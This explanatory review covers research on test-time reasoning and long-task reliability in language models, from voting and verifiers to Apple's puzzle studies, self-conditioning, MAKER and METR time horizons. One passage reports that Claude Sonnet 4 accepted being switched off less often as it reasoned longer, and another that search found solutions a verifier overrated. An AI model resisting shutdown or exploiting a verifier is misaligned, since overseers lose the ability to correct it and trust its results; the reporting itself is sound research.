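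The simplest way to choose between parallel answers is a vote, in which the most common answer wins even without a majority. If the right answer comes up 30% of the time and no wrong answer exceeds 10%, a large vote will almost always pick the right one. But if the right answer comes up 30% of the time and one wrong answer comes up 40% of the time, adding more votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

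The alternative is to let a verifier score each solution. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined the two methods by adding up the verifier's scores for attempts that reached the same answer. If three attempts give 12 and score 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, their total of 1.2 would beat a single attempt that gives 15 and scores 0.9.

### How much the extra computation helps

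Snell and colleagues tested PaLM 2-S*, a Google model, on 500 competition problems. They trained one version to revise its earlier answers, and its answers kept improving over more revisions than it had seen in training. But it also turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones, so they picked the best answer from the whole chain of revisions instead of taking the last. With this method, revising did slightly better than making the same number of independent attempts.

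The best method depended on how hard the problem was. Revision alone worked best on easy problems, where the first attempt was usually close to correct. Harder problems needed a mix of revisions and fresh attempts, presumably because revision can't fix a bad approach. On the hardest fifth of problems, searching with a verifier made little progress however much compute it used.

Snell and colleagues could match or beat ordinary parallel sampling with as little as a quarter of the computation, for example 64 attempts instead of 256, by choosing the method according to each problem's difficulty. But they estimated difficulty from 2,048 sampled answers per problem and didn't count the computation this took. Their approach therefore saves computation only if difficulty can be estimated with much less of it.

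They also found that, on problems a small model sometimes solved, giving it extra test-time compute could let it beat a model 14 times larger that used the same total computation. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on MATH-500. A verifier guided the small model and accounts for part of this result.

Searching harder for solutions that a verifier scores highly can also make answers worse. On easy problems, Snell and colleagues' more aggressive search became less accurate as it was given more compute, because it found solutions that the verifier overrated. Some of these ended in repetitive steps with almost no content.

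The gains from forcing a model to keep thinking are more limited. s1-32B rose from 50% to 57% by solving two more problems out of thirty, and its gains had levelled off by the sixth "Wait". Preventing the model from ending its reasoning too many times made it repeat itself in loops. On MATH-500, adding "Wait" twice did not change its score of 93.0%, and blocking the ending twice without adding a word lowered it to 90.2%.

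Muennighoff and colleagues argue that sequential thinking scales better than voting, because even 64 votes from the original model couldn't match s1-32B. That comparison is unfair, since s1-32B had extra training. When they tested s1-32B itself, a search guided by a verifier scaled better than asking for more steps. When allowed 512 steps, the sequential version also overran its context window on 12 of the 30 problems.

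Results from 2026 also show large gains from longer thinking in some conditions and almost none in others. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on reasoning effort in the Standard harness but hardly at all in the one that preserved its earlier reasoning. This may be because the model used much of its extra thinking in the Standard harness to rediscover what it had already worked out. On Humanity's First Exam, Google DeepMind's test of simple questions, extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text.

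### Easy questions

*Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) describes overthinking as spending tokens on thought that brings little or no improvement. Easy questions leave little room for improvement. In *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025), 17 models that answered without a separate thinking stage got between 81% and 97% of the easy questions right. The same models scored between 4% and 32% on the harder questions, so thinking could help much more there.

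*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* gives an example of overthinking. One problem was to find how many bolts of fibre a robe needs if it takes two blue bolts and "half that much" white. R1 quickly reached the right answer, three, then went back three times to what "that much" referred to. On the school maths problems of GSM8K, it wrote 1,388 tokens on average without a limit. A token limit could cut this nearly in half with little loss of accuracy. Because the researchers imposed the limit themselves, this is good evidence that much of the text was unnecessary.

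### Leaving a good idea too early

A model can also waste tokens by not staying with one approach. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this underthinking in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*. They studied R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview on hard mathematics and science questions, and used another language model to mark each change of approach. On average, wrong answers used 3.25 times as many tokens as right ones and changed approach about five times as often.

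Frequent switching might only mean that the model had no good ideas. To find out, Wang and colleagues gave two other models each abandoned line of thought, together with the correct answer, and asked whether it could lead there. They then scored each wrong response by

underthinking = 1 − (tokens up to the end of the first promising thought) / (all tokens)

If no thought was promising, the score is zero. In one case, QwQ found a workable approach within 411 tokens, spent another 7,270 on other approaches, and then guessed. That gives a score of 1 − 411/7,681, or about 95%.

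Over 70% of the wrong responses contained at least one promising thought according to this test, but the judges made too many mistakes for that figure to be reliable. In a check on 90 examples, they approved about 18% of the wrong thoughts. If a response contained ten wrong thoughts and the judges' errors were independent, they would approve at least one about 87% of the time (1 − 0.818¹⁰).

The proposed remedy provides better evidence because it changes the model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues lowered the probability of words that introduce a new approach, such as "alternatively", and report that QwQ's accuracy improved on all their tests without retraining. Some of the switching between approaches must therefore have been harmful. The same penalty might well hurt a model that needs to abandon a bad approach.

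### Twenty cycles on one problem

The round-table problem in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* shows how a check can lead to rumination. The task is to count the ways to seat eight people around a table if three of them (Pierre, Rosa and Thomas) want to sit together, with rotations counted as the same seating. R1 first treated the three as a block, which makes six units with the other five people. The six units can go around the table in 5! = 120 ways, and the three can sit in 3! = 6 orders within the block. This gives the correct answer, 120 × 6 = 720.

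R1 then checked this answer. In its second cycle, it fixed Pierre's seat, got 2 × 120 = 240, and raised the question of which answer was right. By the thirteenth cycle, it was fixing different people's seats and had got 240 again. In the eighteenth, it began a new formula and dropped it at once. In the twentieth, it returned to Pierre, put Rosa and Thomas on either side of him, and got a third answer, 2 × 2 × 120 = 480.

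Fixing Pierre's seat is a sound second method for checking the result, but R1 carried it out badly. Pierre can sit in the middle of the three or at either end, and R1's 240 matches only the middle case. Each of the three cases allows 240 seatings, so the full count is 3 × 240 = 720. The figure of 480 comes from counting the middle case twice. R1 didn't find the missing cases in the eighteen cycles that followed the second.

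The study also sampled 50 chains of thought from R1 for each of the 30 problems from AIME 2024 and sorted them into five groups by length. On several problems, accuracy rose with length and then fell. The same pattern appeared when R1 multiplied numbers of seven to eleven digits. However long it thought, R1 always succeeded with numbers of up to six digits and almost always failed with numbers of more than twelve.

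Stopping R1 at the peak, which the study calls a "sweet spot", wouldn't necessarily improve its answers. The study offers two possible reasons for the decline. R1 may start with a wrong approach and keep trying until it gives up, in which case stopping it earlier would only produce a wrong answer sooner. Or it may find the right answer and then reason its way to a wrong one, in which case stopping it earlier would help. The study warns against reading these results as evidence against test-time compute in general.

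### Lingering near an almost-correct answer

Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, offer a physical explanation for slow reasoning. They studied looped models, which reason without writing anything, rather than chain-of-thought models like R1. A looped model repeatedly applies the same layers to a hidden state, a long list of numbers, until the answer encoded in that state stops changing. The models included small networks for Sudoku, mazes and coloured-grid puzzles, and Parcae, a looped language model with 140 million parameters that they trained further on the arithmetic game Countdown.

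A looped model usually starts from an arbitrary hidden state. Lai and colleagues kept the model and puzzle fixed, tried a 200 × 200 grid of slightly different starting states, and counted the loops each one needed. Neighbouring states needed similar numbers of loops on easy puzzles, but on hard ones a tiny change could make the model need far more. A map of the loop counts for hard puzzles showed intricate, fractal-like patterns that looked alike at different magnifications.

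To measure how irregular a map was, they divided it into small boxes and calculated the entropy of each:

S = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

pᵢ is the share of the box's starting points that needed a particular number of loops. If they all needed the same number, S is zero. The average S over all boxes rose strongly with the average number of loops, which the researchers used to measure difficulty.

The slow runs passed close to saddle points. A saddle point is like a mountain pass, where a ball rolling down from a peak slows and almost settles before rolling into a valley. When the researchers decoded the hidden state near such points, they found nearly correct answers, such as a Sudoku grid with a repeated digit or a path that led to a dead end.

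They also saw saddle points appear in a small network as it learned to solve systems of equations. Early in training, the network settled quickly, but usually on a wrong solution. After about 150,000 training steps, its accuracy rose abruptly, and the wrong solutions where it used to stop became saddle points, which slowed it down but let it leave.

Lai and colleagues conclude that hard problems inevitably cause slowdowns in modern AI models, but they tested only looped models. They also left out maps where fewer than 90% of the starting points reached the model's final solution, or where more than 1% ran out of loops. Their main results therefore describe models that took a long time and then settled, so they can't explain a model that never stops. The same mathematics may not apply to R1's return to 240, which looks similar from outside, because a chain of thought grows with every token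 and its sampling is random.

### Tasks where more thinking hurts

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks where accuracy falls as a model reasons for longer. They asked for different amounts of thinking and, separately, took five unrestricted answers to each question and ranked them by length.

The simplest task is to say how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange. The prompt also includes up to five irrelevant statements about probability or, in another version, irrelevant computer code. The answer is always two. In their reasoning, the models get distracted, consider the simple answer, and then return to the distraction.

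In a third task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study predicted grades best, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 thought for longer, it gave less weight to study and more to sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predicted grades less well. Showing it other students' grades largely corrected this. The last task used logic puzzles in which clues determine, for example, who lives in which house. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1.

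| Task | When asked to think more | In naturally longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, with irrelevant mathematics | Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to 85–90%; o3 was stable | Opus 4 fell similarly; R1 fell from 70% to 30% with five distractions |
| Counting, with irrelevant code | Opus 4 fell to about 80%; o3 improved; R1 hardly changed | Opus 4 fell less; o3 was mixed; R1 was stable |
| Predicting grades, no examples | Opus 4 and R1 got worse | Mostly flat or irregular |
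| Logic puzzles | Opus 4 rose, fell and recovered; o3 was irregular; R1 fell | All three fell |

The middle column matters more for someone deciding how much thinking to ask for. It shows that Opus 4 did worse on the counting tasks. The instruction may have contributed, because telling a model to think very hard about an apple and an orange suggests that the question contains a trick. But Opus 4 also got worse without any such instruction, so this can't be the whole explanation.

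On the logic puzzles, the fall is much clearer in the right-hand column, but the answers there may be long because they were already going wrong. Models worked through the clues systematically in the shortest answers, while in the longest they often tried every arrangement and questioned sound deductions.

A variant of the counting task supports the idea that models match familiar patterns. The prompt describes a room where two people probably share a birthday, as in a famous probability puzzle, and the model must say how many rooms there are. Models often tried to solve the famous puzzle instead. In the budget experiment, o3 did better when extra distractions made the puzzle harder to recognise.

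Gema and colleagues also asked models how they would feel about being switched off. With more reasoning, the share of answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4 and rose from 72% to 76% for o3. Trends on most of the other safety questions were weak or irregular. These questions have no correct answer, so the change shows only that a model's stated attitude can depend on how long it thinks.

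The researchers built these tasks to find failures, and they found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests, including GSM8K. Longer thinking can make answers worse, but the study gives no estimate of how often it does in ordinary use. The models it tested also date from 2025 or earlier.

### Errors that repeat and errors that scatter

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether a model that fails tends to make the same mistake every time or a different one. They wanted to know whether future AI systems are more likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently or to fail unpredictably. They split the error into two parts:

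error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance measures how much its answers differ from that average. The study calls variance divided by total error "error-incoherence". A score of 0 means the model makes the same error every time, and a score of 1 means its errors are entirely inconsistent. The score describes the spread across answers, so each answer may still read well.

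Suppose two models each choose the right option out of four 40% of the time. When they are wrong, the first is equally likely to pick any of the other three options, while the second always picks B. Measured by squared differences, one of the study's three measures of error, both models have a total error of 1.2. The first model's variance is 0.72, so its incoherence is 0.72/1.2, or 60%. The second model's variance is 0.48, so its incoherence is 40%.

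Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The models' errors were more incoherent, meaning more scattered across attempts, on questions where the models naturally reasoned for longer. Those questions were also harder, so the researchers then split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer half had about the same accuracy, but its errors were still substantially more incoherent.

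Larger reasoning budgets, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. The study's main finding, that models become more incoherent the longer they reason, therefore holds when the model determines how long it reasons, but mostly not when a user raises the budget. Hägele and colleagues suggest that larger budgets help models backtrack and correct errors, but the companies don't publish how the budgets work.

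Whether repeated attempts can help depends on the kind of error. Averaging ten independent answers divides the variance by ten but leaves the bias unchanged. In the example, the first model's error would fall from 1.2 to about 0.55 and the second's only to about 0.77. Hägele and colleagues confirmed with o4-mini that variance falls this way. Averaging works for questions, where a user can keep only the combined answer. It is much harder to apply to a model that takes actions, because a deleted file or a sent email usually can't be undone for a second attempt.

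## Why do models fail when a simple task is made longer?

A longer task gives a model more chances to make a mistake. If it gets each step right with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the result, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. The length at which it succeeds half the time is

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

If errors are independent, a model with 99% accuracy per step has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps. The two models would score almost the same on a test of single steps, but the second can handle tasks ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this arithmetic to argue that scores on short tasks can make progress look slower than it is.

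The formula assumes that the error rate stays constant and that the model never corrects an error. Neither assumption holds reliably for language models.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning. The model receives a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. If the first word is "apple" (12) and the second is "chair" (−5), the correct totals are 12 and then 7.

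The first tests used open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without a chain of thought. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But the best, Qwen3-32B, got through 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its attempts. Larger models lasted longer, although the task required no extra knowledge. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, so a constant error rate can't explain the failures.

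Accuracy might decline because the text gets longer, or because earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as right if it followed correctly from the previous total, even when that total was wrong.

With a flawless history, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which must be an effect of length. Three much larger models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were nearly perfect. But even their accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect called self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues suggest that it comes from training models to continue a text in the most likely way, since a page of wrong sums is likely to be followed by another wrong sum.

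Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models with thinking switched on. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce correct answers rather than likely continuations. The software also deletes the thinking from earlier turns, so each turn starts without it. The models' chains of thought didn't refer to their earlier answers. Presumably the models added up the numbers again, which avoids relying on a wrong total but is a different task from keeping a running one.

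For a model without thinking, deleting old turns from the context window also helped. This works here because each new total depends only on the last total and the new word. It would be riskier in a long programming project, where an early decision may still matter hours later. Telling models to check their earlier totals was less successful. Some used up their context window on the checks, and others made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

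In another experiment, the models received all the words at once and had to give the final total. Sinha and colleagues searched for the longest list that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without writing out steps, even the largest models managed no more than six words. Reasoning models did far better. The last column of the table shows the per-step accuracy that would give each length if errors were independent and equally likely at every step.

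| Model | Steps at 80% success | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

GPT-5 handled lists 18 times as long as those Gemini 2.5 Pro handled, but the implied difference in accuracy per step is less than 0.2 percentage points. These per-step figures are rough, because a model can add the numbers in any order and may group them.

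It is harder to tell how much self-conditioning matters in realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read notes on failed attempts at three tests of AI agents, which are models that act through software. They judged that about 48% of the failures on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based simulation), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 20% on GAIA (questions for a general assistant) resembled self-conditioning. But an agent may keep repeating a bad search simply because it can't come up with a better one, so this is much weaker evidence than the experiment with invented histories.

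### Keeping count and recognising repeats

A single accuracy score may not show which part of a long task went wrong. Serval (2026) therefore scored the parts separately in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*. Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, had to process 400 records one at a time. For each record it wrote a running count, copied a code and added two numbers. If the code had come up before, it had to report a duplicate instead.

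In 20 runs, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. But its chance of a first error in recognising duplicates rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half of the task to 1.1% in the second. It didn't get worse at recognising a code from 5 or 40 steps earlier. Some of the late errors were failures to recognise codes from 150 or 300 steps back, which could only come up later in the task. In others, the model mistook a new code for an old one, which happened 39 times in the second half and once in the first.

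Self-conditioning probably isn't the whole explanation. Serval found a similar rise when counting only errors that followed a completely correct history, although that left just five late errors on each of the two computers.

The perfect count was fragile. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs. When Serval added ten to one of the model's own counts, the model carried on from the wrong number in all 20 runs. Repeating a line with the correct count before each record brought the model back to the right number within two steps. The same line also prevented errors when the irrelevant text was present. Over 200 steps, no run with the line had a counting error, compared with 15 of 20 without it.

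A program that already had the answer supplied the correct count, so a model couldn't use this method to repair itself. But the result suggests that software should store an important value and keep showing it to the model, instead of relying on the model to copy it forward. Serval's evidence comes from one small model doing a very simple count, and letting the model think might well change the result.

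### Apple's four puzzles

Researchers at Apple drew a more pessimistic conclusion from tasks that get longer. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that they could enlarge without changing the rules:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** Move a stack of n disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
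- **Checkers Jumping:** Swap n red and n blue checkers on a row with one empty space. Checkers can only slide or jump forwards. The shortest solution has (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing:** Get n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World:** Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order, moving only the top block of a stack.

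The researchers mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek's R1 with its conventional counterpart V3. They also tested o3-mini and a smaller model distilled from R1. They took 25 samples from each model at each puzzle size, and a program checked every move. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens.

On the smallest puzzles, models without thinking matched or outperformed those with it, and used fewer tokens. Thinking helped on medium-sized puzzles. On the largest, the accuracy of both kinds of model fell to zero, even with many attempts. The reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, until about the size where their accuracy collapsed. Beyond that size they wrote less, although they had plenty of tokens left. This drop in length was most pronounced in o3-mini.

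Shojaee and colleagues conclude that these models fail to develop general problem-solving abilities. For Tower of Hanoi, though, small errors could compound to produce much the same curve. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so if the error rate per move stays constant, it roughly squares the chance of solving the puzzle. A model that solves 90% of puzzles with six disks would solve 81% with seven, 65% with eight, 43% with nine, 18% with ten and 3% with eleven. A plot of these success rates against the number of disks looks like a collapse, even though the model is equally reliable on each move throughout.

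R1's results are compatible with a constant error rate per move. It solved 18.2% of the puzzles with eight disks and none with nine. At a constant error rate, it would have solved about 3% with nine, and there would have been about a 43% chance that all 25 attempts failed. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks, yet failed before move 50 with twelve, which suggests that the error rate wasn't constant.

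Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed at River Crossing with three pairs, going wrong at about the fourth move of a solution that takes only 11. Yet it was nearly perfect on the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves. Even if it had solved only 90% of those Hanoi puzzles, the same error rate per move would give it about a 96% chance of getting 11 moves right. In River Crossing, it had trouble choosing valid moves. In one chain of thought for two pairs, it wrongly reported that a rule had been broken. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles may be rare on the web, so the models may have seen few examples in training.

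### Does it help to be given the method?

Shojaee and colleagues also put a solution method in the prompt for Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping. They expected this to save the models a lot of work, but accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size as without it.

The Checkers Jumping result is less surprising than it sounds, because the method in the prompt tries one move after another and backs up whenever it gets stuck, so the model still had to search for the solution. The Tower of Hanoi result is easier to interpret because the method given for that puzzle produces the right moves directly. If a model fails equally often with and without that method, difficulty finding the method probably didn't cause the failures.

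Sinha and colleagues also class the mistakes of Apple's models as failures of execution, since the models followed a correct plan for many moves before going wrong. Shojaee and colleagues treat the inability to carry out a method consistently as a limit on reasoning itself. The two groups largely agree on what the models did and disagree about whether execution is part of reasoning. The distinction affects the remedy, because a model that has the method but loses its place might need only a better way to keep track of the position.

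### Did the models run out of space?

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the design of the tests caused the collapse. Claude Opus did most of the writing, and Lawsen later called the comment a joke, but its objections are specific enough to check.

One objection is that the longest solutions don't fit within the models' token limit. Lawsen estimates ten tokens per move, so a solution for twelve disks takes about 41,000 tokens and one for thirteen about 82,000, which is over the limit. Apple's paper now leaves out puzzles with more than twelve disks. But the models' accuracy collapsed at around eight disks, where the solution takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen grants that this is far below the limit and suggests that models stop early to keep their answers short. In someone else's replication, one model wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making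 this too long, I'll stop here."

Shojaee and colleagues have a good reply to the objection that models fail only because they cut long answers short. In the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255. A model that was merely abbreviating its answer would leave out moves at the end rather than break the rules a sixth of the way through. A tendency to avoid long answers could still explain part of why models reason less on the largest puzzles.

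Critics also blamed the random choice of tokens, since a long answer gives a model many chances to pick a wrong one. Shojaee and colleagues tested this by making R1 always pick the most probable token. It then failed with eight disks, slightly fewer than before. R1's most probable choice was wrong at some moves, so randomness doesn't fully explain its mistakes.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. The models did this with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, although the comment gives no exact figures and acknowledges that there were few trials. Shojaee and colleagues reply that using a program defeats the purpose of the test, as using software would in a calculus exam. Both points are reasonable. A model that can write the program knows the method, but the program is a textbook exercise that it has probably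 seen many times. Writing it is also little evidence that the model could carry out the moves itself.

A smaller objection concerns Blocks World. Lawsen quotes a prompt that requires the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than just any valid solution. But the prompt in the revised version of Apple's paper requires only a sequence of moves that works.

### Puzzles with no solution

Lawsen's most damaging point is that the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people have no solution. Apple tested such puzzles and counted every answer as a failure. Lawsen adds that this scoring penalised models for correctly recognising that a puzzle was impossible, but gives no example of a model doing so.

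Shojaee and colleagues have removed these puzzles, explaining that a larger boat "fundamentally changes the problem structure" from six pairs up. They do not say plainly that the removed puzzles are impossible to solve. They are right, however, that most of the failures began at three pairs, where a solution exists, so removing the impossible puzzles weakens the study but does not overturn its result.

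*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) repeated the river-crossing test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable puzzles and ten attempts at each. The model reliably solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs when the boat held four people. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs when the boat held three.

The success with 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds, because a boat for four allows a simple routine. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is across, which takes 197 trips. Each actor always stays with their agent, so the routine never breaks the rules. With a boat for three, two pairs can't cross together, so the solver has to split pairs up without leaving an actor with another agent while their own is absent.

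Still, the comparison separates length from difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Pro could repeat an easy pattern for nearly 200 moves but often failed a much shorter puzzle that needed careful planning. It also rarely failed puzzles with a two-person boat. If these included the case of three pairs, the early failures that Apple reported are specific to the models it tested.

### One stage at a time

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also split Tower of Hanoi into stages. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only the next few moves, then started a new request from the position it had reached. Each answer was short, so the output limit no longer mattered, but the model's success rate still dropped at about eight disks. Two copies of the model that took turns and discussed the puzzle did worse, struggling with as few as four disks. Their moves were usually legal, but they moved disks back and forth without getting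 closer to a solution.

In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 a software tool that kept track of the puzzle for them. The models made one move at a time, and the tool blocked illegal moves and showed the new position. Their accuracy collapsed at fewer disks than when they wrote out the whole solution at once. The models got stuck in loops. With eight disks, they repeated their earlier moves about 40% of the time when they came back to a position they had already visited.

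The self-conditioning experiments suggest that having the full history of moves in each model's input may have kept the loop going, even though it should have made the loop easier to detect, because a record of the same few moves makes those moves a likely continuation. Su and colleagues didn't test that explanation, and they ran each puzzle only once per model. The models that used the tool seem to have had thinking switched off, so the result may not apply to reasoning models.

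These experiments show that splitting up a task isn't enough by itself. Errors still accumulate over the stages unless something catches them.

### A million moves by majority vote

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) presents a way to catch these errors. Its system, MAKER, completed a Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, describe MAKER as an extreme form of splitting up a task. Each request to the model covers a single move and includes only the information needed for that move, so the model never sees a long history. The system discards suspicious answers and repeats the request until one answer leads every other by a set number of votes.

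Suppose that each vote is right with probability p, that votes are independent, and that there is only one wrong alternative. If an answer needs a lead of k votes, the right one wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99 and a lead of three votes, the wrong answer wins about once in 970,000 moves, so the chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves is roughly 34%. With a lead of four, it rises to about 99%. With a single vote per move, it is practically zero. A few extra votes help this much because the error rate per move falls exponentially as the required lead grows, while the risk of failing the whole task grows at most in proportion to the number of moves.

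The designers did the planning, though. They divided the puzzle into single moves, gave the model the strategy for choosing each one, and wrote the software that passed on the position and counted the votes. Since a program could print the same moves, the result matters mainly for tasks that no program can do. Many of those tasks are harder to divide, and votes are hard to count when two good answers can look different, as two paragraphs of a report would.

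MAKER shows that compounding errors don't have to limit a system built around a language model, even if they limit the model on its own. Its success depends on the right answer being the most common one at every move.

### Steps that voting can't fix

Pushkin and Abbé, of EPFL and Apple, found that this condition fails in Checkers Jumping. They gave the models a simple winning strategy, so the models didn't need to search for one, and asked for one move at a time along with the resulting position. Most moves were easy, but with twelve or more checkers of each colour, o4-mini got a few moves wrong more than half the time. GPT-5.2 did so with fifteen of each colour. In Tower of Hanoi with up to twelve disks, however, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every move.

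More votes don't help with these moves, because the model tends to give the same wrong answer each time. One such move is enough to ruin the whole solution. Each request starts afresh from the last accepted position, so all later moves build on the wrong one. Pushkin and Abbé call this a "no-recovery bottleneck".

Their method, LEAD, gives the model a little more context at the difficult points:

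1. The system asks for the next move several times. If all the answers agree, it accepts the move.
2. If they disagree, it asks the model to continue for eight moves, starting once from the current position and once from the one before.
3. It throws out any continuation that contradicts a move it has already accepted.
4. It takes the next move from each remaining continuation and repeats the process until one answer leads by three votes.

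A model can do better on a hard step if it starts slightly earlier in the task. On its hardest move with fifteen checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 was right 50% of the time when it started at that move, 74% when it started one move earlier, and 100% when it started two moves earlier. Correct earlier moves seem to help the model, much as a history full of errors harms it.

With LEAD, o4-mini solved 76% of the puzzles with thirteen checkers of each colour, which take 195 moves. It solved none when Pushkin and Abbé removed the starts from earlier positions. GPT-5.2 solved 80% of the puzzles with seventeen of each colour, which take 323 moves, but only after they increased the number of initial votes. With fewer votes, the model's answers too often contained the same mistake, and the system accepted it without further checks. The method still has this weakness because it detects a hard move only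 when the answers differ.

The extra reliability requires many more tokens. At 195 moves, o4-mini used about 7 million tokens per solution, or about 36,000 per move, compared with 1.5 million per solution for ordinary voting. It is also unclear how much of this help current models would need, because GPT-5.2, the newest closed model in any of these experiments, ran at low reasoning effort, and several stronger models have come out since.

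When the models made a mistake, they had usually picked the right move but written down the new position incorrectly. In a long row of identical letters, o4-mini tended to leave out a red checker, and GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue one. Pushkin and Abbé suggest giving each checker or square its own number, as the disks in Tower of Hanoi already have, but they haven't tested this. If numbering made the hard moves easy, the difficulty would have been copying a row of identical letters, and longer puzzles would have been harder mainly because that row was longer.

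## How long a real task can a model complete reliably?

A time horizon measures a real task, such as finding a fault in unfamiliar software, by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. It uses time because nobody can count the steps in such a task the way a program can count the moves in a puzzle.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of a task. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For tasks without reliable times, it uses estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

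The model attempts each task six times, with software that lets it run commands and see the results. METR then fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures. The curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, H is the 50% horizon (the task length at which the formula gives 50% success), and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve reaches 80%. The fit uses the logarithm of human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten to twenty.

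A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take human professionals, not how long the model works. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's professionals start each task without background knowledge, much like a newly hired freelancer, and someone who already knew the project would often be faster. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model could replace an employee for two hours. METR also excludes work that divides easily into independent pieces, and counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

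A 50% horizon also describes average success across tasks of that length, so a model's chance of success on a single task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes when METR first tested it. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an independent 50% chance on each attempt, it would succeed six times out of six on only one task in 64. Retrying would therefore help with some of its failures, but many of them would happen again.

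### From half a minute to sixteen hours

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, reports that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. A revised version gives OpenAI's o3 a horizon of about 110 minutes. METR enlarged the set of tasks in January 2026. The table gives rounded 50% horizons, mostly from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

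| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 2026 | at least 16 hours |

METR added the last entry in May 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. It also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

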